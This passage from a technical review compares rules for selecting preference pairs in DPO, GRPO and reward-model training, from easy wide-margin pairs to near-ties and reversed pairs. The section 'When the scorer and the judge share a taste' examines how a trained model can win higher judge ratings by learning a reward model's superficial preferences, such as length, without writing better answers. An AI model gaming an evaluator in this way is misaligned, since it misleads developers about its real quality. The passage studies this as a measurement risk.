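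The GRPO result is compatible with *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), which favours difficult examples for GRPO when the annotation budget is limited. That study measures the difficulty of prompts, and its hard examples are problems that the model often fails to solve. If the model fails on most attempts and succeeds on a few, the group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them is wide. If it always solves a problem, every response gets the same reward, so GRPO has no training signal. A developer could therefore select hard prompts and easy comparisons at the same time.

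### When the scorer and the judge share a taste

Experiments with an oracle assume that the oracle is right. In practice, a reward model or another language model decides which pairs are clear, and a language model usually judges the trained model as well. If both favor the same superficial features, keeping easy pairs could improve the trained model's evaluation results without improving its answers.

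*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) argues that the gap in a reward model's scores can depend too much on the responses and too little on the prompt, which makes the model generalize poorly to new prompt-response pairs. A response might then get a large margin for its length or confident tone, even if it answers the question badly. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 provides both the labels and the final judgement, so a large positive explicit margin means that the reward model's scores strongly favor the response the judge preferred.

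Deng and colleagues' results show some sign of this. In the 6,000-pair experiment, BeeS beat the full dataset by an average of 3.8 points in raw win rate but only 2.4 points after correcting for length. More than a third of the apparent improvement therefore came from the judge's preference for longer answers. The correction covers only length, so a shared preference for headings or a particular tone would still count as quality.

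Other results suggest that shared taste is not the main cause. On HH, the reward model's clearest pairs did no better than random ones, although GPT-4 was the judge there too. On TL;DR, where humans supplied the labels, the clearest pairs beat random ones by almost 20 points. In the experiment with repeated rounds of sampling, models trained on pairs selected by BeeS finished with higher win rates than models trained on all the pairs, and their answers were slightly shorter, so the judge was not merely rewarding length.

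A judge with the same flaw as the scorer would give a higher rating to a student that had learned the scorer's mistakes. This risk is greatest when the scorer is wrong and the labels are right. In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, a student trained on easy examples then learns those mistakes, while training on the whole pool would avoid them. Human judges, or mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, would give a cleaner test.

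## The case for keeping hard pairs

The case for hard pairs usually starts from the DPO gradient, which gives almost no weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide implicit margin. On this view, most easy pairs are redundant, and a developer should use computing time on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin.

### Keeping the smallest implicit margins

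*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) turns this argument into a selection rule. It adds that a label is least predictable, and so most informative, when the model scores both responses equally. Under Bradley-Terry, a label has an entropy of 1 bit at a margin of zero and about 0.28 bits at a margin of 3. The selection procedure has three stages.

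1. Compute the implicit margin of every pair in the pool, using an existing model that has already been through DPO and the version of it from before DPO. Qi and colleagues used two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.
2. Rank the pairs from the smallest margin to the largest.
3. Keep the lowest part of the ranking, usually 10% of the pool, and train a different model on it.

The procedure follows only loosely from the gradient argument, because the weights depend on the implicit margins of the model being trained. Margins from another model can at best predict which pairs the new model will learn quickly. Some evidence suggests they do, since scorers from three model families selected sets of similar quality. The weight is also only one factor in the gradient. The other is the difference between the two responses' own gradients, which is close to zero if the responses are nearly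 identical.

A more serious gap concerns negative margins. The weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero, so the pairs with the largest weights are those where the model disagrees with the label. Qi and colleagues get a peak at zero by restricting the argument to margins of zero or more, and they call negative margins undesirable. But their rule ranks pairs by the signed margin, not its absolute value, so it selects the most negative pairs first. If their scorer disagrees with the labels in 20 to 30% of pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues' reward model did on most of its datasets, then every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative margin. Many of the pairs they call difficult would then be reversed pairs by implicit margin, not hard ones.

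The rule still worked better than random selection. Qi and colleagues tested it on four datasets: SHP, which contains human preferences, and three with synthetic labels. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. They tested the language model on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows RewardBench accuracy and length-controlled win rates. The "lowest" and "random" sets each contain 10% of the pool.

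| Dataset | Pool | RewardBench: lowest margins | Random | Whole pool | AlpacaEval 2: lowest margins | Random | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |

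Choosing the pairs with the lowest margins beat random selection in all eight comparisons. The leads on AlpacaEval 2 are only about one point, too small to mean much individually, but their consistency across four datasets is some evidence of a real advantage. On a fifth dataset, Anthropic's HH, the reward model scored 70.5% with the lowest-margin pairs, 68.0% with random pairs and 71.1% with the whole pool.

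How the selected tenth compares with the whole pool depends on the measure. With DPO, the selected tenth did about as well or better on every dataset. With reward models, its overall score was higher only on SHP. Qi and colleagues describe these overall scores as averages, but they don't match the plain averages of RewardBench's four categories. By those plain averages, the selected tenth scored higher on three of the four datasets.

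The largest gains over random selection came in the "Chat-Hard" category, which tests subtle differences between responses, with gains of 14 points on Skywork and 12 on SHP. In the reasoning category, models trained on the selected pairs did worse than those trained on random pairs on three of the four datasets. On Skywork they scored 61%, compared with 84% for training on the whole pool. Training on hard pairs seems to have made the models better at judging subtle differences, as the pruning theory would suggest, but worse at some other comparisons. Selecting by margin may also have changed the mix of tasks in the training data, which would produce a similar pattern.

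None of the rival methods simply kept the easy pairs. One selected text that compresses poorly, another maximized variety, and a third, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, preferred pairs with large margins that its scorers were confident about. Qi and colleagues' rule beat this third method on all four datasets in both tests, by 0.1 to 3.1 points. But the third method also filters by uncertainty and uses its own scorers, so the result doesn't directly compare keeping the hardest pairs with keeping the easiest pairs from the same ranking.

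Qi and colleagues also varied the fraction of SHP pairs they kept. The reward model's accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest 5% of margins, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and about 70% with anything from 30% to the whole pool. The drop at 5% is more likely due to many wrong labels among the most negative margins than to a shortage of data, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as in the successful UltraFeedback set. The next 5% of the ranking probably contains enough good pairs to compensate. Training on a random 5% would have shown whether the amount of data was the cause, but they don't report that result.

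Length explains little of the advantage. The selected Skywork pairs were about 7% longer than average, but choosing the longest tenth of the pairs gave 73.0%, compared with 75.9% for the tenth with the lowest margins. Dividing each response's implicit reward by its length made the selection worse. The method also saved time, assuming a suitable scorer had already been trained. Scoring the Skywork pool, selecting a tenth of it and running DPO took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the whole pool.

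These results are hard to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that pairs with implicit margins near zero did worse than random ones on all three of their datasets and that the most negative pairs did far worse. The amount of data cannot fully explain the disagreement. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues kept about 6,100 pairs from a pool of 61,000, while Deng and colleagues kept 6,000 from nearly the same pool and found that large implicit margins beat random selection. The leads over random selection also do not grow with the pool. For reward models, they were largest in the two smallest pools. But the two studies used different scorers. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the pool, while Qi and colleagues used a larger model that had finished its preference training elsewhere.

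A low implicit margin from a strong scorer can mean either that the label is wrong or that the label is right and the scorer could still learn from it. Huang and colleagues' "alignment potential" is meant to separate these cases by comparing a pair's explicit margin with its implicit one.

### Choosing a harder rejected response

A developer with many responses to each prompt can make training harder without discarding any prompts, by pairing the best response with a close competitor instead of an obvious failure. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, do this with a method called Hard Preference Sampling. For each prompt, the highest-ranked response is the chosen one, and the method draws the rejected response $y$ from the others with probability

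$$q(y)=\frac{e^{\gamma r(x,y)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma r(x,y_j)}},$$

where $r$ is the score from a separate reward model and the sum runs over all the lower-ranked responses. A positive $\gamma$ favours high-scoring rejected responses, which leave a small explicit margin. If three rejected responses score 2, 1 and 0, then at $\gamma=1$ the method draws them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At $\gamma=5$, it draws the best of the three over 99% of the time.

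The idea of keeping hard pairs comes from image recognition and related fields, where wrong examples that closely resemble the right answer have proved especially useful. Zou and colleagues argue that a model that can tell the best response from its closest alternative will also reject the worse ones. They worry most about harmful responses. A loss that ranks every response rewards the model for preferring a mildly harmful answer to a very harmful one, but they want the model to reject both.

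Three theorems support the method, though none shows that hard rejected responses are better than easy ones for a given amount of data.

- Theorem 1 bounds the distance between the trained parameters and the ideal ones. With $m$ prompts and $n$ responses each, the bound is proportional to $n/\sqrt{m}$ for their loss and $n^2/\sqrt{m}$ for a loss that fits the full ranking. The bound does not contain $\gamma$, so it would be the same if the method favoured easy responses. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.
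- Theorem 2 shows that as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the loss approaches the one in which the rejected response is always the hardest available.
- Theorem 3 shows that in this limit, and with unlimited rejected responses, the best parameters maximize the implicit margin between the top response and its closest rival.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 100 generated responses per prompt. Ordinary DPO paired the best response with the worst. On HH, hard sampling raised the average implicit margin between preferred and rejected responses from 0.35 to 2.72. But a second reward model, not used in training, scored the two models' answers almost identically, at 0.430 and 0.431, and their word overlap with the preferred human-rated answers also barely differed. A wider implicit margin therefore shows that the model has learned to separate the pairs, but not that it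 writes better answers.

Direct comparisons were more favourable to hard sampling. On HH, a large language model acting as judge preferred the hard-sampling model's answers in 59% of cases and ordinary DPO's in 14%, and the rest were ties. Twenty human raters scored answers to 30 questions, giving the hard-sampling model an average of 3.93 out of 5 and ordinary DPO 3.82, a small difference. It is odd that the judge's preferences showed a large improvement when the reward model's scores showed none, and the human ratings are closer to the reward model's result.

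Even if the improvement is real, it may be due more to a weak baseline than to near-ties. Xiao and colleagues found that the worst of many samples makes a poor rejected response, and the worst of 100 is an extreme case. Any less extreme choice might have beaten it, including one that still left a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

Zou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model saw the easiest rejected responses first and the hardest ones last. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar order to train models to reason. Its first phase uses pairs with wide margins to train the choice of a strategy, and its second prioritizes pairs with margins below 0.15 between attempts that follow the same strategy. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one reason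 to postpone hard pairs: they hold a useful signal but can destabilize training with a preference loss. An easy-to-hard schedule resembles the pruning theory's account of coarse and fine information, except that the developer uses both kinds of pair and changes only their order.

### How much one comparison reveals

Fisher information provides a better argument for hard pairs than gradient size does, because a large update can be a bad one. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. With enough independent labels, the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the labels' total Fisher information.

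Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\mathbf{w}$, and let $\mathbf{x}$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The true margin is then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, and one Bradley-Terry label contributes the information

$$\mathcal{I}=p(1-p)\,\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top},\qquad p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

The first factor also appears in Kolossov and colleagues' formula and is largest for ties. The second grows with the square of the difference between the responses. With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the margin equals the feature difference, so a larger difference lowers the first factor and raises the second. The last column of the table gives the number of labels needed to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1.

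| True margin | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 | 240 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 1,100 |

The most informative pair therefore has a margin of about 2.4, between a near-tie and the widest gap. At that margin the better response wins 92% of the time, so most people would call the pair easy. Near-ties are the least informative pairs in the table, because two responses that barely differ reveal almost nothing about how much the feature matters.

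The claim that close comparisons are the most informative often concerns a different unknown, which may be why it seems to contradict this result. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) calculates how much information a label gives about the reward difference itself, not about the weights behind it. That information is $p(1-p)$ without the squared feature difference, so it peaks at an even split. It also scales with the square of the labeller's attention, so a labeller who responds half as strongly to the reward difference supplies at most a quarter as much information. If people pay less attention to close calls, hard pairs lose some of their theoretical advantage.

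*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a related argument for comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. A reward model in effect estimates the probability that one response wins and converts it into a margin, which magnifies errors when the probability is near 0 or 1. Mistaking 50% for 51% changes the margin by 0.04, while mistaking 95% for 96% changes it by 0.23. This matters if the developer needs accurate margins, but an error of 0.23 in a margin of 3 is harmless if the reward model only has to pick the better response.

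With more than one feature, hard pairs can become the best choice, provided that the responses differ. Suppose that accuracy and brevity both have a true weight of 1, and consider three pairs:

- One response is more accurate by 2 units and less brief by 2 units. The margin is zero.
- The responses are near-duplicates, which differ in the same way but by only 0.1 units. The margin is again zero.
- One response is better by 2 units on both features. The margin is 4.

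In this example, a developer most needs to learn how the labeller trades accuracy against brevity. One label on the first pair gives 2 units of information about that trade-off, one on the second gives 0.005, and one on the third gives none. The third pair reveals only the overall scale of the weights, which does not change how a reward model ranks responses. An explicit margin can't distinguish the first pair from the second, although a label on the first gives 400 times as much information about the trade-off.

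This also explains why Kolossov and colleagues' formula favoured the hardest fifth of pairs so strongly in the earlier calculation. With thousands of features, most of the difference between two typical responses lies in directions that don't affect the margin. Two responses can therefore have the same reward and still differ greatly, so selecting pairs with small margins reduces the feature difference only slightly. In a pool where the pairs with the smallest margins mostly contain two wordings of the same response, the same selection would discard most of the information.

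*Reviving The Classics* (2025) concludes that, in reward modelling, the feature differences should vary widely and the comparisons should not be lopsided. One of its scoring rules is the determinant of the total information matrix. The determinant is zero if the selected pairs leave any direction of the weights unmeasured, so even a thousand copies of one informative comparison would score zero.

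All these calculations assume that the model has been trained on enough labels for its weights to be roughly right. Like the pruning theory, the statistical argument therefore supports hard pairs only when data is plentiful. The need for enough labels may also explain why Wibisono and colleagues' oracle experiment found the opposite.

### Which comparisons to buy

The same mathematics applies when responses are cheap to generate but labels are expensive, which is the case Han and colleagues study. They look for the comparisons that lead DPO to the best final model, as measured by DPO's underlying regularized objective.

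A design $D$ in their framework is a probability distribution over all the possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the implicit margin with respect to the model's parameters. In a linear model, this is $\beta$ times the difference between the responses' features. The design then has the information matrix

$$\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}\big].$$

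After training on $n$ labels, the model falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by some gap. Under conditions on smoothness, coverage and the correctness of the model, Han and colleagues prove that with high probability the gap is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

and that no method of estimation can bring the average gap below a smaller constant times the average of the same expression. Here $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the inverse of the information matrix, restricted to the directions that comparisons can reveal. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction of the parameters affects the model's output. Because the upper and lower bounds have the same form, the trace is the right quantity to minimize, up to constants.

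Suppose there are two independent directions, where $I$ has entries $a$ and $b$ and the design supplies information $s$ and $t$. The trace is then $a/s+b/t$, and for a fixed total $s+t$ it is smallest when $s:t=\sqrt{a}:\sqrt{b}$. If one direction matters nine times as much as the other for the model's output, it should get three times as much information, which still leaves a quarter of the total for the less important direction.

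The ideal design depends on the parameters that training is supposed to find, so Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead. They prove that this makes the design worse by at most a factor that depends on how far apart the two sets of parameters are. In simulations where the theory's assumptions held, this practical design did nearly as well as the ideal one. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and choosing responses to which the reference model assigned high probability worked badly.

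This design does not favour near-ties, even though it is described as seeking informative comparisons. Its matrix contains the squared feature difference but not the factor $p(1-p)$, so in the one-feature example it would always choose the widest gap available. The bounds can match without that factor because the assumptions confine rewards to a fixed range, which keeps $p(1-p)$ above a minimum that is included in the constants. Those constants can be large, since $p(1-p)$ is 14 times higher at a tie than at a margin of 4. In practice the design selects responses that differ widely in ways that matter for the model's output, whether or not their rewards are close.

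The first test on a real language model used GPT-2-large and IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In one task, Han and colleagues generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting comparisons, while the baseline used the first 175. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, while the baseline used the first two responses. In both tasks, models trained on the designed comparisons reached a higher reward at the same distance from the reference model, averaged over 30 independent runs in the first task and 80 in the second.

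The second test trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on subsets of HH's 160,800 training pairs. The budgets were 50% and 60% of the pool (80,400 and 96,480 pairs), and the baseline used the first pairs in the list. GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers to 500 test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses. The designed sets gave higher win rates than the baseline at both budgets and at all three levels of randomness in the models' output.

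Both tests support choosing comparisons by how informative they are, but neither distinguishes hard pairs from easy ones. The HH test also kept at least half the pool, whereas Qi and colleagues kept only 10%, so the HH result is weak evidence about what to do when labels are very scarce.

### Hard prompts are not hard pairs

The largest reported gains from difficult data come from *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, which selects prompts for GRPO. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye consider a developer who can afford answers to only 10% of the available problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the untrained model solved it in several attempts. On GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, the model attempted each problem five times. They then trained it separately on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth and a random tenth, with the same number of training steps for each.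 The table gives the gains in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Hard problems gave the best results every time, but they beat random ones by only 1 to 5 points. The large gaps were between hard and easy problems, because three of the four models gained so little from easy ones. The fourth, Llama, was much weaker at the start and gained almost as much from easy problems as from hard ones. The pruning theory predicts this pattern if a weak model still needs the coarse information in easy examples. The paper also reports that only hard problems improved results on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, but the improvement was one question out of 15.

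The gains follow from GRPO's need for mixed results within a group. When a model solves a problem with probability $s$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-s^{G}-(1-s)^{G}.$$

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, and 34% for one that it solves either 5% or 95% of the time. Very easy and very hard problems are therefore equally unhelpful at first. As the model improves, hard problems become more useful and easy ones less so, because its success rate rises towards 50% on the hard problems and towards 100% on the easy ones. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest tenth of problems had mixed results, compared with 4% on the easiest tenth.

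Even the hardest tenth contained problems the model could sometimes solve. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five initial attempts, so a recorded success rate of zero doesn't mean the problem is impossible. A set of truly impossible problems would give GRPO no signal.

A right answer on GSM8K earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, however hard the prompt, so every comparison that contributes to training has the widest possible explicit margin. Differences between two correct solutions, the kind that make a pair hard, have no effect on GRPO training with this reward. A developer who can pay for 750 worked problems has good reason to choose difficult ones, but the experiment gives no reason to pay for labels on pairs of nearly equal responses.

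## Whether the two sides measure the same difficulty

Some of this literature confuses hard prompts with hard pairs. Studies that rank the same kind of pairs by "reward margin" also often define that margin differently, so a pair that counts as easy in one study can count as hard in another. Some of the disagreement about which pairs to keep comes from these differing definitions.

The table shows how the main selection studies measured difficulty. Most kept the pairs at one end of the ranking, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, kept those in the middle.

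| Study | Margin | Signed or absolute | Scorer | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Explicit | Signed | Separate reward model | Largest margins |
| Deng and colleagues | Implicit | Signed | Small model after DPO on 2,000 pairs | Largest margins |
| Lin and colleagues | Explicit | Absolute | Reward model trained on the same pairs | Largest margins |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Explicit | Absolute | Reward model treated as an oracle | Largest margins |
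| Qi and colleagues | Implicit | Signed | Another model after full DPO | Lowest margins |
| Huang and colleagues | Explicit minus implicit | Absolute | Reward model, and the model itself before preference training | Largest differences |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit, with a second score | Signed | The model itself after a short warm-up | Middle of the ranking |

The studies that favour easy pairs mostly rely on explicit margins, while Qi and colleagues' case for hard pairs rests on implicit ones.

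### Near-ties and reversed pairs

The "hardest" pairs are near-ties if the ranking ignores the sign of the margin, but they can be reversed pairs if it uses the sign. Four invented pairs show the difference.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to the reward model, not yet learned | 5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear to the reward model, already learned | 5 | 4 | 0.02 |
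| Close call | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear to the reward model, but the trained model disagrees | 5 | −4 | 4.02 |

DPO loss falls steadily as the signed implicit margin rises, so keeping the pairs with the highest loss selects the last pair first. Keeping the pairs with the smallest absolute implicit margins selects the unlearned pair and the close call, but passes over the last pair as if the model had already learned it. Keeping the pairs with the smallest explicit margins selects only the close call.

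Deng and colleagues link the "difficult" examples in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* to the most negative margins in their own data. If they are right, that paper's warning against difficult examples applies mainly to reversed pairs and offers little guidance on near-ties.

### How closely the margins agree

Deng and colleagues found the weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins on all four datasets they examined, so it is not specific to UltraFeedback. If two rankings of 60,000 pairs were unrelated, the easiest 6,000 pairs by explicit margin would include about 600 of the 6,000 easiest by implicit margin and about 600 of the 6,000 hardest. One study could then recommend the pairs with the largest explicit margins and another those with the smallest implicit margins, and their selections would overlap no more than random samples do.

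A weak correlation might mean that one of the measures is mostly noise. The strong correlation between implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters is evidence against this, because independent noise would not be correlated across models. But both models belong to the same family, and DPO's implicit reward adds up log-probabilities over every token of a response, so they could share a bias related to length. The correlation therefore shows that the implicit margin is repeatable, but not that it tracks quality.

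### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues combine the two margins. In the derivation of DPO, the best possible model's implicit margin on every pair equals the explicit margin under the true reward. They therefore treat the explicit margin as a target, the implicit margin as the model's current position, and the difference as what remains to be learned. They call this difference the alignment potential:

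$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r_\theta$ is the trained model's implicit reward. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same thing. The explicit margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3, so the potential is only 0.6. The pair is easy for the reward model, but the trained model already separates the responses almost as widely as the reward model does.

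The absolute values are meant to handle mistakes by the reward model. In another example, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and tells the model to reply "No answer" if the passage does not say. It doesn't, but the reward model preferred a response that gave a name, with an explicit margin of 6.2. The language model favoured the correct response, so its implicit margin was −5.5. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would make this mislabelled pair look very valuable. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

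To test this more widely, Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs under each version of the score and had GPT-4 judge a sample of 1,000. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels more often when the score used absolute values. However, this version also excludes pairs on which the language model is confidently wrong and the reward model is right, and the language model could learn a lot from those pairs.

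The absolute value around the explicit margin makes no difference in the paper's data, because the reward model assigned the labels. But on human-labelled data, a pair with an explicit margin of −5 and an implicit margin of zero would have a potential of 5, so the rule would select a badly reversed pair as one of the best.

Another difficulty is that DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training. The alignment potential would then equal the explicit margin, and the rule would simply keep easy pairs. Huang and colleagues avoid this by borrowing the implicit reward from SimPO (simple preference optimization), a variant of DPO without a reference model:

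$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. This is the response's average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. The resulting margin measures which response the model already finds more probable, whereas DPO's measures how far preference training has shifted the model towards the chosen one. The two can differ even in sign.

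The explicit and implicit margins also have different units. Huang and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation and then multiply the implicit margin by a weight, which they set to 1 or 2.5 in their selection tests. If the weight is very small, the rule keeps the pairs with the largest explicit margins, and if it is very large, the rule keeps those with the smallest implicit margins. Because the score needs a weight, it is harder to interpret as a distance from a target, since a pair that the model has learned perfectly may not score zero.

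### Both kinds of selection can work

Huang and colleagues tested the score on pools of about 60,000 pairs, keeping the top 40%, or about 24,000. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, both already post-trained, and compared four ways of choosing pairs: alignment potential, largest explicit margins, smallest absolute implicit margins and random selection.

Alignment potential gave the best results on both models. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also came first when a different reward model labelled the pairs for Llama, and when Gemma was trained with DPO instead of SimPO. Part of its lead may come from its adjustable weight, which the rules based on a single margin lack.

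The results of those simpler rules matter more for the dispute about easy and hard pairs. Huang and colleagues report that performance in these pools improved when they selected pairs with large explicit margins, which are easy for the reward model, and also when they selected pairs with small implicit margins, which the language model did not yet separate.

The pools suited both rules. Each pair contained the best and worst of five responses by the reward model's scores, so close calls were probably rarer than in human-labelled data, and the rejected response never scored higher than the chosen one. A small implicit margin was therefore more likely to indicate a clear preference that the model had not yet learned. In a pool full of near-ties, selecting pairs with small implicit margins would pick many of those near-ties.

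Alignment potential gives little reason to keep pairs that the reward model scores almost equally. It can never exceed the absolute explicit margin, so for these pairs it is near zero or negative. They rank highly only if the model being trained has already learned nearly all the clear pairs.

### The convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues also prove that selecting pairs by how much is left to learn can speed up training. Their theorem uses a different score from their experiments. It is the absolute difference between the two signed margins,

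$$M_1=\big|\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big|,$$

where $r$ is now the true reward. If a training procedure always picks the pair with the largest $M_1$, it needs fewer than half as many updates as random sampling to reach a given error.

The proof is short. Take a single prompt with $K$ possible responses, and let each response's error be its implicit reward minus its true reward. With the ideal learning rate, an update on a pair moves both responses' errors to their average. This reduces the variance $V$ of the errors by the squared difference between the two errors, divided by $2K$. For a random pair the squared difference averages $2V$, but for the most different pair it is at least $4V$. After one update,

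$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{new}}]=\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)V\ \text{(random)},\qquad V_{\text{new}}\le\Big(1-\frac2K\Big)V\ \text{(largest } M_1).$$

With ten responses, reducing the typical error to a tenth takes about 44 updates with random pairs and at most 21 with the selected ones. The advantage was larger in Huang and colleagues' simulations, where random sampling needed about six times as many updates.

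The assumptions are far from ordinary preference training. Every combination of prompt and response has its own parameter, so training on one response doesn't carry over to similar ones. The reference model gives every response the same probability, and the learning rate is ideal at every step. Training uses exact Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of single labels. The procedure also rescores every pair after each update, whereas in the experiments Huang and colleagues scored the pairs once, before training, with an imperfect reward model.

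The change of score also affects which pairs are chosen. If the reward model's scores were used as the true reward, the Zulu pair would have an $M_1$ of 11.7 and be among the first chosen, but alignment potential excludes it. The theorem supports training on the model's largest errors when the target is correct, while using the practical score helps avoid training toward a wrong target. Because the theorem assumes exact preference probabilities for every pair, it also can't show how the best choice changes with the amount of data.

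### The same pair in different models

Alignment potential depends partly on the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a pair that helps one model may harm another. They start from the influence function, which estimates how training on a pair $d$ changes a model's loss on a separate validation set:

$$\text{IF}(d)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;d).$$

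The score is the dot product of the gradients of the validation loss and the pair's loss. A small update on the pair should reduce the validation loss if the score is positive and increase it if the score is negative.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on held-out test pairs and made their average implicit margin negative. With the highest third, test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. They attribute this to overfitting, with a few margins becoming very large while many others shrink. Only the middle third steadily improved both measures. They therefore discard both extremes and call the resulting criterion the truncated influence function.

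Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model took about 10 hours, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that took 5 minutes. One is the signed implicit margin after brief training. The other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They kept the pairs in the middle range of both scores, between 52% and 64% of the pool.

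They compared this rule with several others on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts over those the same model gave before DPO. Each selected set contains 64% of the pool.

| Pairs used for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random | 75.9% | 64.1% |
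| Largest gaps in GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Largest explicit margins | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Middle of both scores | 87.1% | 71.5% |

GPT-4's scores do not depend on the model being trained, so the rule based on them selects the same pairs for both models. Those pairs beat random ones by about 5 points on Llama but gave no benefit on Qwen. This is reasonable evidence that the value of a set of pairs depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues also found that their rule selected more similar sets for models from the same family than for models from different families. Neither result shows that an individual pair helps one model and harms another. Training each model on the pairs selected for the other would be a more direct test.

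The pairs their rule rejected were worse for training. Training Llama on the rejected 36%, about 17,600 pairs, gave a win rate of 61.2%. Training it on the validation set, a smaller representative sample of 12,227 pairs, gave 73.3%, so the size of the rejected set does not explain its poor result.

Their analysis also shows that the meaning of an implicit margin changes during training. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, pairs with larger implicit margins tended to have more influence early on, with a correlation of 0.67. After five passes through the data, the correlation had dropped to 0.06, probably because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model has already learned. Two studies that use the same formula on the same model can therefore rank the pairs differently if they measure the margin at different points in training.

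### Close in quality or close in wording

Two responses can also be close in wording without being close in quality. A single wrong digit can ruin an otherwise identical solution, while two completely different essays can be equally good. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine both kinds of closeness in a distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.$$

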